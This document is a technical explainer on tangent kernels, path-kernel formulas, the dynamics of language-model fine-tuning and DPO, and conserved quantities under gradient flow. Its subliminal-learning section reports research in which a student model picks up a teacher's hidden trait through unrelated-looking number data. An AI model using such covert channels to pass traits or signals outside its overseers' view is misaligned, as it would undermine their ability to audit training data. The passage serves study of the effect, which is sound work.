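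| (u, v) = (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pairs (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) compute the same function and have the same error, but the slope moves about eight times as fast from (4, 0.25). Among pairs with slope 1, u² + v² has a minimum of 2, when u = v, and no upper limit, so the slope can move away from 1 at any speed of 2 or more. At (0, 0) the kernel is zero, so the slope does not move, even though the error is −2.

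The kernel also changes by different amounts along the two paths. By the time the slope reaches 2, K(1, 1) has doubled from 2 to 4 on the path that starts at (1, 1), but has risen only from 16.06 to 16.43 on the path that starts at (4, 0.25).

### One finite step

Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so the change in the output has further terms. Let g = ∇L(θ), and let H(x) be the matrix of second derivatives of the output at x with respect to the parameters. A Taylor expansion gives

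f_new(x) = f_old(x) − (η/n) Σ K(x, x_i) ℓ′_i + (η²/2) gᵀH(x)g + …

The first-order formula omits the terms in η² and higher. For one step of size 0.1 from (1, 1), it predicts a slope of 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.20. The step takes both parameters to 1.1, so the slope becomes 1.21. The difference of 0.01 is the second-order term, the product of the two parameter changes (0.1 × 0.1). There are no higher-order terms because uv is quadratic in the parameters.

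In general, the second-order term of the product model is η²(a − 2)²a, which depends on the parameters only through the slope a. From (4, 0.25), the first-order formula predicts a slope of 2.60625 and the actual step gives 2.61625, again a difference of 0.01. The prediction is accurate even though the step overshoots the target of 2, which gradient flow would approach without crossing. An accurate first-order prediction therefore does not show that a step stays close to the flow.

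With half the step size from (1, 1), the predicted slope is 1.10 and the actual slope is 1.1025, so the error shrinks by a factor of four. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022, *Can neural networks extrapolate?*) add up the first-order formula over a whole run, recomputing the kernel at each step. For smooth models, they bound the accumulated error by a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes. A run of fixed training time T has T/η steps, so its total error is of order η. If the model is linear in its parameters, H(x) is zero and the first-order formula is exact at every step size.

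### When the flow stops short

The kernel matrix G contains K(x_i, x_j) for all pairs of training inputs. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate (1/n²) Σ ℓ′_i ℓ′_j K(x_i, x_j), which equals the squared length of the parameter gradient. The flow stops when this rate is zero, which can happen with nonzero errors if G has null directions. A null direction is a nonzero list of coefficients c_i for which Σ c_i ∇f(x_i) = 0. To first order, no parameter change moves the training outputs along c. If the loss derivatives ℓ′_i form such a list, the parameter gradient is zero and the flow stops.

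The direct model f(x) = wx cannot exactly fit the two data points y = 2 at x = 1 and y = 1 at x = 2, because no line through the origin passes through both. The kernel matrix on these points has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), so (2, −1) is a null direction. The flow converges to w = 0.8, the best fit the model allows, where the errors are −1.2 and 0.6, a multiple of (2, −1).

The rank of G is at most the number of parameters, so a model with fewer parameters than training examples always has null directions (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020, *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*). The proton-structure fit of Chiefa and colleagues has 763 parameters and 2,968 data points, which leaves at least 2,205 null directions. These null directions need not harm the result. On synthetic data generated from known functions, a few directions with large eigenvalues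 were enough to recover those functions, and the directions the network learned later mostly carried noise.

Null directions matter more when they contain part of the true function. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the kernel matrix to an operator on functions over all inputs and finds that the error left after convergence concentrates near this operator's null space.

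At (0, 0) in the product model, the null direction comes from the parametrisation, because (0, 1) computes the same function and has a positive kernel. Trager and colleagues call such stationary points spurious. They show that a stationary point is pure instead if the parametrisation has full rank there, meaning that small parameter changes can move the function in every direction within the model's set of functions. This condition fails at (0, 0) because no parameter change moves the slope to first order.

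When both the loss functional and the model's set of functions are convex, every stationary point is either a global minimum or spurious. Trager and colleagues prove that for linear networks with one output and a smooth convex loss, any stationary point that isn't a global minimum computes the zero function. So if the product model stalls before its slope reaches 2, its slope must be 0.

In linear networks with a smooth convex loss, spurious points are also never local minima with excess loss. Any local minimum with excess loss is pure, so it comes from the shape of the set of functions. If a narrow layer restricts the rank of the matrices the network can compute, squared loss still has no such minima, but other convex losses can. Trager and colleagues found examples by applying random linear changes of coordinates to the squared distance on rank-one 3 × 3 matrices.

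A spurious stationary point can trap training from many starting values even if it isn't a minimum. One example is θ = 0 in the model a = θ³, where the kernel 9θ⁴xx′ vanishes.

### A positive kernel drives the loss to zero

If the kernel matrix stays away from having null directions, the flow cannot stop short. Let e be the list of training errors under squared loss, so that L = ‖e‖²/(2n), and suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of G is at least λ > 0 throughout training. The errors obey de/dt = −(1/n)Ge, and therefore

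dL/dt = −(1/n²) eᵀGe ≤ −(λ/n²)‖e‖² = −(2λ/n)L.

It follows that e^(2λt/n)L(t) never increases, which gives

L(t) ≤ e^(−2λt/n) L(0).

The loss tends to zero exponentially, even though it need not be convex in the parameters. In the product model started at (1, 1), the kernel never falls below 2, so the loss is at most 0.5e^(−4t). Under the same assumption, the two-class cross-entropy loss also tends to zero, but not exponentially, because the loss derivatives shrink as the fit improves.

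The hard part is showing that the eigenvalue stays above λ while the parameters move, and a bound on how far they travel helps. Along the flow, √L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖²/(2√L), and the inequality above gives ‖∇L‖² ≥ (2λ/n)L. Each unit of distance in parameter space therefore lowers √L by at least √(λ/(2n)). Since √L cannot fall below zero, the total distance is at most ‖e(0)‖/√λ, so it is enough to check the eigenvalue within that distance of the initial parameters. Liu and colleagues prove such a result for gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and the flow.

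In the product model, K(1, 1) is the squared distance of (u, v) from the origin. The start (4, 0.25) is 4.008 from the origin, so the kernel is at least 13.9 everywhere within 0.27 of the start. The parameters can therefore move at most 1/√13.9, or about 0.268, so they never leave this region and the loss must go to zero. From (1, 1), the check fails for every radius r because it would require r(√2 − r) to be at least 1, and this product never exceeds 0.5. The flow from (1, 1) still converges because its kernel grows along the path, so passing the check is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

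Liu and colleagues argue by counting dimensions that singular kernel matrices are rare in large models. With m parameters and n examples, where m is at least n, the parameter settings that give a singular matrix typically form a set of dimension n − 1. The product model has two parameters and one example, so the expected dimension is zero, which matches its single singular point at (0, 0). Even a nonsingular kernel matrix can have a tiny smallest eigenvalue, which makes convergence slow. Du and colleagues proved a lower bound on this eigenvalue for sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, whose kernels barely change during training.

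### Is every trained model a kernel machine?

A kernel machine is a model of the form b + Σ a_i K(x, x_i), where b and the weights a_i are fixed numbers. It compares a new input with each training input and adds up the weighted similarities. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that neural networks work in the same way. Integrating the tangent-kernel equation from time 0 to T gives

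f_T(x) = f_0(x) − (1/n) Σ ∫ K_t(x, x_i) ℓ′_i(t) dt,

where K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. Domingos defines the path kernel P(x, x′) as the integral of K_t(x, x′) over training. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, x_i) then gives

f_T(x) = f_0(x) + (1/n) Σ a_i(x) P(x, x_i),

where a_i(x) is the average of −ℓ′_i(t) over training, weighted by K_t(x, x_i).

Domingos concludes that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples, and that the result casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data. The title includes the word "approximately" because the formula is exact only in the limit of small steps.

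The formula is correct, but its weights depend on the test input x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark. Suppose that training has one example, and that −ℓ′ is 2 for one unit of time and 1 for the next. Three test inputs whose kernels with the training input develop differently get three different results:

| Kernel in the two periods | Change in output | Path kernel | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
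| 1, then 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, then −1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

Because the weights may depend on x, the formula hardly restricts which functions it can represent. Even with a single training example, we can write any function g in this form by setting the weight to g(x)/P(x, x_1) wherever P(x, x_1) isn't zero. Domingos also offers a version in which the loss derivative stays inside the integral and every weight is −1. But the loss derivative is evaluated only at the training input, so the resulting function of two inputs is generally not symmetric and therefore not a kernel.

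Courtois and colleagues conclude that only the time derivative of the network is exactly a kernel machine. At a given moment, the weights −ℓ′_i/n are the same for every x. The trained model adds up many such machines, each with its own kernel. If K_t never changes, it comes out of the integral and the weights don't depend on x. They also don't depend on x in the product model, where the kernel changes in size but keeps the form xx′. Domingos's description fits both cases well, except for the starting function f_0.

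His conclusion about representations is weaker. He treats the model's gradients as predefined features from which gradient descent selects. The architecture fixes the formula for these gradients, but their values depend on the current parameters, which depend on the data, so nobody can compute the path kernel before training the model. The theorem is therefore compatible with a network that learns new features.

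Later work reduces the dependence on small steps. Guo and colleagues extend the path-kernel formula to the average output under stochastic gradient descent, momentum and Adam, with an error of order η. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) adds the next term for gradient descent. This term has the same form as the original integral, but with an extra factor of η/2 and a dot product of gradients weighted by the second derivatives of the loss.

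*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes the error. If we think of the parameters as moving along a straight line during a gradient descent step, the change in the output at x is exactly −(η/n) Σ ℓ′_i k(x, x_i). Here k(x, x_i) is the dot product of the gradient at the test input x, averaged along the line, and the gradient at the training input x_i at the start of the step. In the product model's step from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), the average gradient at x = 1 is (1.05, 1.05) and the starting gradient is (1, 1). Their dot product is 2.1, which gives the correct slope of 1.21.

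This k is not symmetric in its two inputs. Bell and colleagues restore symmetry by labelling each input as "training" or "test" and giving the two labels different features. The trained model is then a sum of kernel machines, one per step. Merging these into one kernel machine requires loss derivatives that stay constant throughout training. For classifiers, they get constant derivatives by treating the final log-softmax, which turns scores into log-probabilities, as part of the model. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, and its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. They also set the last layer's weights to zero at the start, so that the initial output is the same for every input. The merger fails for squared error because its derivative changes as the fit improves.

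The formula reproduced to machine precision the outputs of a small ReLU network trained on three classes of random points in 100 dimensions. For a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, it needed a fine approximation of the average gradient. The match was poor with one evaluation per step and close with 200.

The equivalence is exact, but the kernel now includes much of the training process. The gradient of a log-probability contains the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, so the errors, which change during training, now appear in the features instead of the weights. Computing the kernel also requires the saved parameters from every training step.

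A similar change of viewpoint gives constant weights in continuous time. Let z be an example consisting of an input and its answer, and let ℓ(z) be the model's loss on it. Under gradient flow,

ℓ_T(z) = ℓ_0(z) − (1/n) Σ Q(z, z_i),

where Q(z, z′) is the integral over training of the dot product of the parameter gradients of ℓ(z) and ℓ(z′). Q is symmetric and every weight is −1/n, so the change in the loss, unlike the change in the output, is always an exact kernel machine. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses this loss path kernel to bound the error on new data, including for networks whose parameters move far from their starting values.

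## Predicting one fine-tuning step in a language model

The path-kernel formulas describe a whole training run, but predicting a single step requires only the current kernel. Researchers can therefore use the first-order formula to estimate how training a language model on one answer changes its other answers. They mostly apply it to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an already capable model further on a smaller dataset.

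### The three factors

A language model is a classifier over the V tokens in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns its scores into probabilities π_k. Suppose one gradient descent step trains the model to follow prompt x_u with the token y_u. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the change in the log-probabilities after another prompt x_o as

Δ log π(x_o) = −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u) + terms of order η².

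The error term G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores at x_u. For cross-entropy, it equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. K is the tangent kernel of the scores, a V × V matrix that converts this error into score changes at x_o. The softmax term A takes the average of these changes, weighted by the current probabilities at x_o, and subtracts it from each one. A token therefore becomes more likely only if its score change is greater than this average.

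During training, the model predicts each token of the supplied answer from the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, so every position is its own classification problem. The formula adds up the effects of all trained positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, simplifies the calculation by following only the first token.

Predicting many steps means applying the formula repeatedly. A and G are easy to update because they depend only on the current probabilities. The kernel K is harder because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries for each pair of positions. The product is most informative when the kernel changes slowly, so that prompts the model treats as similar stay similar, and when the steps are small enough that the neglected terms don't build up. Ren and Sutherland assume that the kernel changes slowly,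 but say that assuming a constant kernel might be too strong for language models. The training data may also change, as in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model generates new training answers at every iteration. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the kernel description on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Fine-tuning often followed kernel dynamics when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. They also extended the kernel to Adam, which rescales its steps in a way that a plain dot product of gradients does not describe.

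### Answers that rise and fall together

Ren and Sutherland tested the qualitative predictions on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They drew 5,000 training examples each from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, datasets that pair every prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. For 500 of the prompts, they also collected other responses, including rephrasings, answers to different questions and scrambled words. They measured the log-probability of each kind of response every 25 updates.

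Training on the preferred answers alone made them steadily more likely. The probability of rephrasings rose slightly at first and then fell, while that of scrambled words fell from the start. The formula accounts for this pattern if the kernel is large between similar answers. Early on, the error term is large and raises the probability of similar answers. As the model learns the preferred answer, the error shrinks and this effect weakens, but the probabilities must sum to one, so other answers become less likely.

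The probability of preferred answers to other training questions also kept rising, even though the model had never seen them paired with the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this contributes to hallucination, because the model may answer one question with phrases it learned from another.

### Where the probability goes in preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on both answers at once. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is

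m = β[log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) − log π_ref(y⁺) + log π_ref(y⁻)].

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this training, and β is a positive constant. The loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's log-probability falls faster.

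The preferred answer can lose probability during fine-tuning, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the preferred and rejected answers both lose likelihood on test data as well. Ren and Sutherland attribute the lost probability to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely answer moves probability onto the model's top answer.

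A softmax over three answers shows the effect. Let A be the model's top answer, B the preferred answer and C the rejected one, with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose first that each score has its own parameter, so the kernel is the identity matrix. Reversing a cross-entropy step on C, with a step size of 1, changes the scores by +0.80, +0.15 and −0.95. B's score rises, but its probability falls because A's score rises much more:

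| Answer | Before | Push C down | Push A down | Push B up and C down | The same with linked scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, top answer | 0.800 | 0.902 | 0.743 | 0.652 | 0.850 |
| B, preferred | 0.150 | 0.088 | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0.118 |
| C, rejected | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.032 |

To first order, pushing down an answer with probability p raises another answer's probability only if that probability exceeds Σ π_j² − p. Pushing down C gives a threshold of 0.665 − 0.05 = 0.615, which only A exceeds. Pushing down A gives a negative threshold, and both other answers gain. For a softmax classifier with fixed features, Ren and Sutherland prove that the answer pushed down always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains.

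The squeezing effect alone does not explain why DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer, because DPO also pushes that probability up. If the two answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the softmax probabilities cancel in the error term, leaving an equal push up on B and down on C. With separate scores, B then rises to 0.333 (fifth column).

B's probability can fall in this single-token case only if the kernel links the scores. The last column uses a kernel with 1 on the diagonal, 0.9 between B and C, 0.2 between A and B, and −0.2 between A and C. Because B and C are so similar, the two pushes nearly cancel, and their scores change by only +0.1 and −0.1. A's score rises by 0.4, so B becomes less likely even though the log of its ratio to C increases by 0.2, which lowers the DPO loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* reports displacement in real models trained on one prompt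 with single-token answers. When the preferred and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the tokens that gain the most probability are often opposite in meaning to the preferred one.

Squeezing has more opportunity to occur in longer answers because, once the two answers diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text and the softmax terms no longer cancel exactly. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer can then squeeze probability onto the most likely token at each position, and this change can affect other answers through the kernel.

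In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, every kind of response they had collected eventually lost probability. To find where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position along the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). The other answers lost probability faster when the model had undergone more ordinary fine-tuning before DPO, which had made its distribution more peaked. These observations fit squeezing well, although they do not show how much of the effect comes from the softmax and how much from the kernel.

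The proposed fix is to train on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so pushing them down later squeezes less. Ren and Sutherland tried it on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared the responses to 1,000 test questions with those of the standard procedure, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku as judges:

| DPO epochs | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku |
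|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training slightly hurt the model before DPO and helped it afterwards. The two judges disagree considerably about the size of the gain.

Later work locates the problem in different factors of the step. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the decomposition to models that process images and text, and traces the problem to the error term, because DPO keeps pushing on rejected answers that are already easy for the model to reject. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly along directions of high curvature, and proposes an optimizer that penalises curvature. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) linearises the margin around the initial parameters, which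 turns DPO into logistic regression on gradient differences. This simplification requires the kernel to stay nearly fixed.

### A student that shares the teacher's starting point

One-step arguments can also relate two models. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a student can pick up a trait from a teacher through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In the paper's best-known experiment, a language model instructed to love cats continued lists of numbers, and a second copy of the model, trained only on those numbers, also favoured cats.

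Their theorem concerns a teacher and a student with the same initial parameters θ₀. If the student takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, then to first order the step cannot move the student away from the teacher in parameter space.

The proof takes a few lines. Let d be the teacher's total parameter change and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs at θ₀ on the chosen input. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jd. With squared loss, the student's step is therefore

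s = ηJᵀJd, and so s · d = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The inequality still holds when averaged over several inputs. The product is zero only if the teacher's change does not change any of the imitated outputs to first order.

If the teacher took one gradient step on its loss L_T, then its step is d = −ε∇L_T(θ₀) for some ε > 0. The student's step s changes L_T by about ∇L_T · s = −(s · d)/ε, which is never positive. To first order, then, imitating the teacher on unrelated inputs cannot raise the student's loss on the teacher's task.

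The product model becomes an example if we add a second output. Let the task output be uvx and the auxiliary output be uwx, and start the teacher and student at u = v = w = 1. One step of size 0.1 on the task point x = 1, y = 2 raises the teacher's u and v to 1.1 and leaves w unchanged. We then train the student to match only the teacher's auxiliary output at x = −1, where the teacher gives −1.1 and the student gives −1. One step of size 0.1 raises the student's u and w to 1.01. The student's task slope, uv, therefore rises from 1 to 1.01, towards the teacher's 1.21, although the student was not trained on any task data.

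A student that starts at w = −1 initially computes the same task function, but its auxiliary output has the opposite sign. The same imitation step lowers u to 0.79, and the task slope falls too. When the student and teacher start from different parameters, the student's step also depends on differences that the teacher's training did not cause, so the inequality no longer holds.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this test on handwritten digits. The teacher learned to classify digits through ten class outputs, while its auxiliary outputs received no training. They then trained the student to match only the auxiliary outputs, on images of random noise. The student classified 75.16% of real digits correctly when it shared the teacher's initialization and 9.52% when it didn't, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Freezing the layers shared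 by the class and auxiliary outputs removed the effect, while training only those layers gave 73.11% accuracy. The student therefore learned about the digits through parameters that affect both kinds of output.

They also reproduced the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student named cats as its favourite animal in 91.1% of responses, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a control student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

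### From one step to thousands

The theorem covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. A large change in the teacher makes its outputs easier to distinguish from the original model's, but it also makes the linear approximation used in the proof less accurate. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem the lack of a concise theory that predicts large-scale training behaviour from individual updates.

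Another difficulty is that Adam rescales the gradient, which removes the guarantee that the student's step cannot raise the teacher's loss to first order. The guarantee would still hold if teacher and student used the same fixed positive scaling factors, because these would cancel in ∇L_T · s. But Adam computes the factors from each run's own gradients, so they generally differ.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the alignment persists through five epochs of Adam on the digit task. At each step, they compared the student's imitation gradient with the gradient of the digit-classification loss. Over 100 random seeds, the dot product of the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps on average. Their mean cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so they were almost perpendicular. The students still reached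 a mean accuracy of 55%.

This tiny alignment mattered. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component of the imitation gradient along the classification gradient whenever the dot product was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. A gentler remedy, which penalises early departures from the original model's outputs, still left accuracy at 49%. In this small network, at least, the one-step mechanism operates throughout training.

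To explain this, Li and colleagues split the accumulated effect into a part that always favours the teacher's task and two disturbances, one from changing gradients and one from other training examples. They argue that the disturbances average out over many steps, but they assume that both have zero mean, which is hard to establish for a real training run.

For language models, the evidence is more mixed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weight matrices and training a low-rank matrix to add to each. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student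 trained under a ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

These results don't contradict the theorem, because their teacher is the original model with an added instruction. Its parameters have not changed, so d is zero and the proof does not apply. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait to a direction in the model's activations. Removing the teacher's direction from the training data prevented transfer, and removing the student's direction from the original model's activations eliminated nearly all of the effect.

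Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, changed the teacher's parameters by fine-tuning. They found transfer in Pythia-160M even when they trained all the student's weights with plain stochastic gradient descent, which needed a much higher learning rate than Adam, so transfer requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer. They also found transfer between models with different initializations, which *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued was impossible. The theorem does not settle this, because it gives a shared initialization only as a sufficient condition.

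Transfer was usually much weaker between models with different initializations than between models with the same one. When students learned from a teacher built on the same Pythia model, 97% of runs showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any control run. The median gain among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When initialization and data order both differed, only 19% of runs exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Random numbers drawn with the biased teacher's frequencies preserved 40–92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in the OLMo models.

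Tang and colleagues also tested larger models by giving the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. But these include probabilities for animal names, even when the training text mentions no animals. In a related test that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer within Pythia-160M and almost eliminated it from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

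## When the function's motion depends on the function alone

In the small distillation example, two students computed the same task function but moved in opposite directions, because they differed in a parameter that cannot be inferred from the task function. No equation for the task function alone could have predicted both motions. In other models, the function follows a self-contained flow, in which its velocity is determined by the current function and constants set at the start of training.

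Under gradient flow, the parameters affect the function's velocity only through the tangent kernel. If the function and the initial constants determine the kernel, the flow can therefore be computed without tracking the parameters. This holds for models that are linear in their parameters, because their kernel never changes. It also holds for the model a = θ³, where the kernel changes but the slope a determines θ. The kernel at x = 1 is 9θ⁴ = 9|a|^(4/3), so the slope obeys da/dt = 9|a|^(4/3)(2 − a).

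### One conserved number in the product model

In the product model, the slope a = uv does not determine u and v, but gradient flow supplies the missing information. Since du/dt = (2 − a)v and dv/dt = (2 − a)u,

d(u² − v²)/dt = 2u(2 − a)v − 2v(2 − a)u = 0.

So u² − v² keeps its initial value c throughout training. The kernel at x = 1 is u² + v², and (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v² = c² + 4a². Therefore

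da/dt = −√(c² + 4a²)(a − 2).

The parameters now enter only through c, and each value of c gives a different flow. Three starts with slope 0.01 differ widely:

| Start (u, v) | c | Initial speed of the slope | Time to reach slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| (1, 0.01) | about 1 | 1.99 | 0.47 |
| (4, 0.0025) | about 16 | 31.84 | 0.043 |

With c = 0, a small positive slope grows roughly like e^(4t), so training starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again near the target. When |c| is large, the square root hardly changes and the slope follows the direct model's path about |c| times as fast. The slope can get stuck at zero only when c = 0, since for any other c it crosses zero at speed 2|c|.

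A single slope can only move up or down, so c affects its speed but not its path. With several inputs, the conserved quantity can also change the direction of motion. Let f(x) = u(v · x), where v is now a vector, and let z = uv be the vector of coefficients. Gradient flow conserves u² − ‖v‖², and z moves according to

dz/dt = −(u²I + vvᵀ)∇L(z).

The matrix multiplies the part of the gradient along z by u² + ‖v‖² and the perpendicular part by u²:

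| Start with z = (1, 0) | Multiplier along z | Multiplier perpendicular to z |
|---|---|---|
| u = 10, v = (0.1, 0) | 100.01 | 100 |
| u = 1, v = (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| u = 0.1, v = (10, 0) | 100.01 | 0.01 |

From the last starting point, z can change length quickly but at first barely changes direction. In *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) eliminate the parameters as in the scalar case. With c = u² − ‖v‖², they find u² = (c + √(c² + 4‖z‖²))/2 and vvᵀ = zzᵀ/u², so the flow of z is self-contained as long as u isn't zero.

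### Finding and counting conserved quantities

A conserved quantity h(θ) is most useful if it holds for every dataset. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes it at the rate

dh/dt = −(1/n) Σ ℓ′_i ∇h · ∇f(x_i).

This is zero for every dataset if ∇h is perpendicular to the output gradient ∇f(x) at every input x. In the product model, ∇f(x) = (vx, ux) and ∇h = (2u, −2v), and their dot product is zero. For the usual losses, the condition is also necessary, because the data can make ℓ′ nonzero at any chosen input.

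Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, use this condition to count the conserved quantities of linear and ReLU networks. A conserved quantity cannot change along the output gradients or along their Lie brackets, which may point outside the span of the gradients. The Lie bracket of two gradient fields gives the direction of any small displacement that remains after the parameters move a little along the first field, then along the second, then back along the first and back along the second. If the gradients and all their repeated brackets span d dimensions throughout a neighbourhood, a model with D parameters has exactly D − d independent conserved quantities there.

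Gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network without biases conserves, for each hidden neuron, the squared length of its outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights. On a two-layer linear network, which computes the matrix Z = UVᵀ, it conserves every entry of UᵀU − VᵀV. Marcotte and colleagues prove that neither network has any further independent conserved quantities, provided the weights avoid certain degenerate values.

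The same kind of balance appears in language models. An attention head compares tokens through two weight matrices Q and K that enter only as the product QKᵀ, so gradient flow conserves QᵀQ − KᵀK. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* lists all the conserved quantities for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one K. Finite steps preserve these quantities only approximately, and some of them drifted during long runs in a language model trained at a constant step size.

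Changing the optimizer or restricting the data can change which quantities are conserved. With momentum, the next step also depends on the current velocity, and the conserved quantities in *Keep the Momentum* (2024) can depend on that velocity and on time. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth, 2026) shows that symmetric data can add conserved quantities under squared loss, with examples in models such as linear and polynomial networks. Under logistic loss, however, a finite symmetry group adds none except at special parameter values.

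Some networks have no conserved quantities. One example is f(x) = a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x). *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) uses this network to study sets that gradient flow never leaves, whatever the data and loss. If the two neurons start out identical, they stay identical, and there is no other restriction of this kind. When the neurons are distinct and have nonzero outgoing weights, the function's flow is still self-contained, because the function's values over all inputs determine all four parameters up to swapping the neurons, and a swap leaves the kernel unchanged. But the function then carries as much information as the parameters, so the equation simplifies nothing. A self-contained flow is more useful when it describes the model with fewer numbers than the parameters do.

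### Conditions on the architecture

Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval study a summary z of the parameters θ that determines the loss, such as the matrix UVᵀ of a linear network. Under gradient flow, the velocity of z is −M(θ) times the gradient of the loss with respect to z, where M(θ) contains the dot products between the gradients of z's entries with respect to θ. They ask when z and the quantities that the flow conserves determine M(θ).

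Marcotte and colleagues require that every small parameter change that leaves z and all the conserved quantities unchanged to first order also leave M unchanged. If such a change alters M, the conserved quantities do not contain enough information to determine M from z. The requirement is necessary when the rank of the conserved quantities' derivatives stays constant. A stronger condition, that no nonzero change leaves both z and the conserved quantities fixed to first order, is sufficient because z and the conserved quantities then determine the parameters locally, and hence M.

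ReLU networks of any depth meet the stronger condition when no weight is zero, if z lists the products of the weights along paths through the network. In a three-layer network with one input, one output and no biases, a path passes through neuron j of the first hidden layer and neuron i of the second. Its product is z_ij = u_i V_ij w_j, where w_j is the weight into the first neuron, V_ij connects the two neurons and u_i is the weight to the output. If the hidden layers have m and n neurons, there are nm + n + m parameters, nm path products and n + m conserved quantities:

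u_i² − Σ_j V_ij² and w_j² − Σ_i V_ij².

With one neuron in each hidden layer, we can write out the elimination. The product z = uVw obeys

dz/dt = −(V²w² + u²w² + u²V²) dL/dz,

and gradient flow conserves p = u² − V² and q = w² − V². Substituting these into z² = u²V²w² gives

z² = V²(V² + p)(V² + q).

For nonzero z, only one value of V² satisfies this equation with all three factors positive, because their product increases with V² over that range. So z, p and q determine V², and therefore u² and w². When p = q = 0, all three squared weights equal |z|^(2/3), and dz/dt = −3|z|^(4/3) dL/dz.

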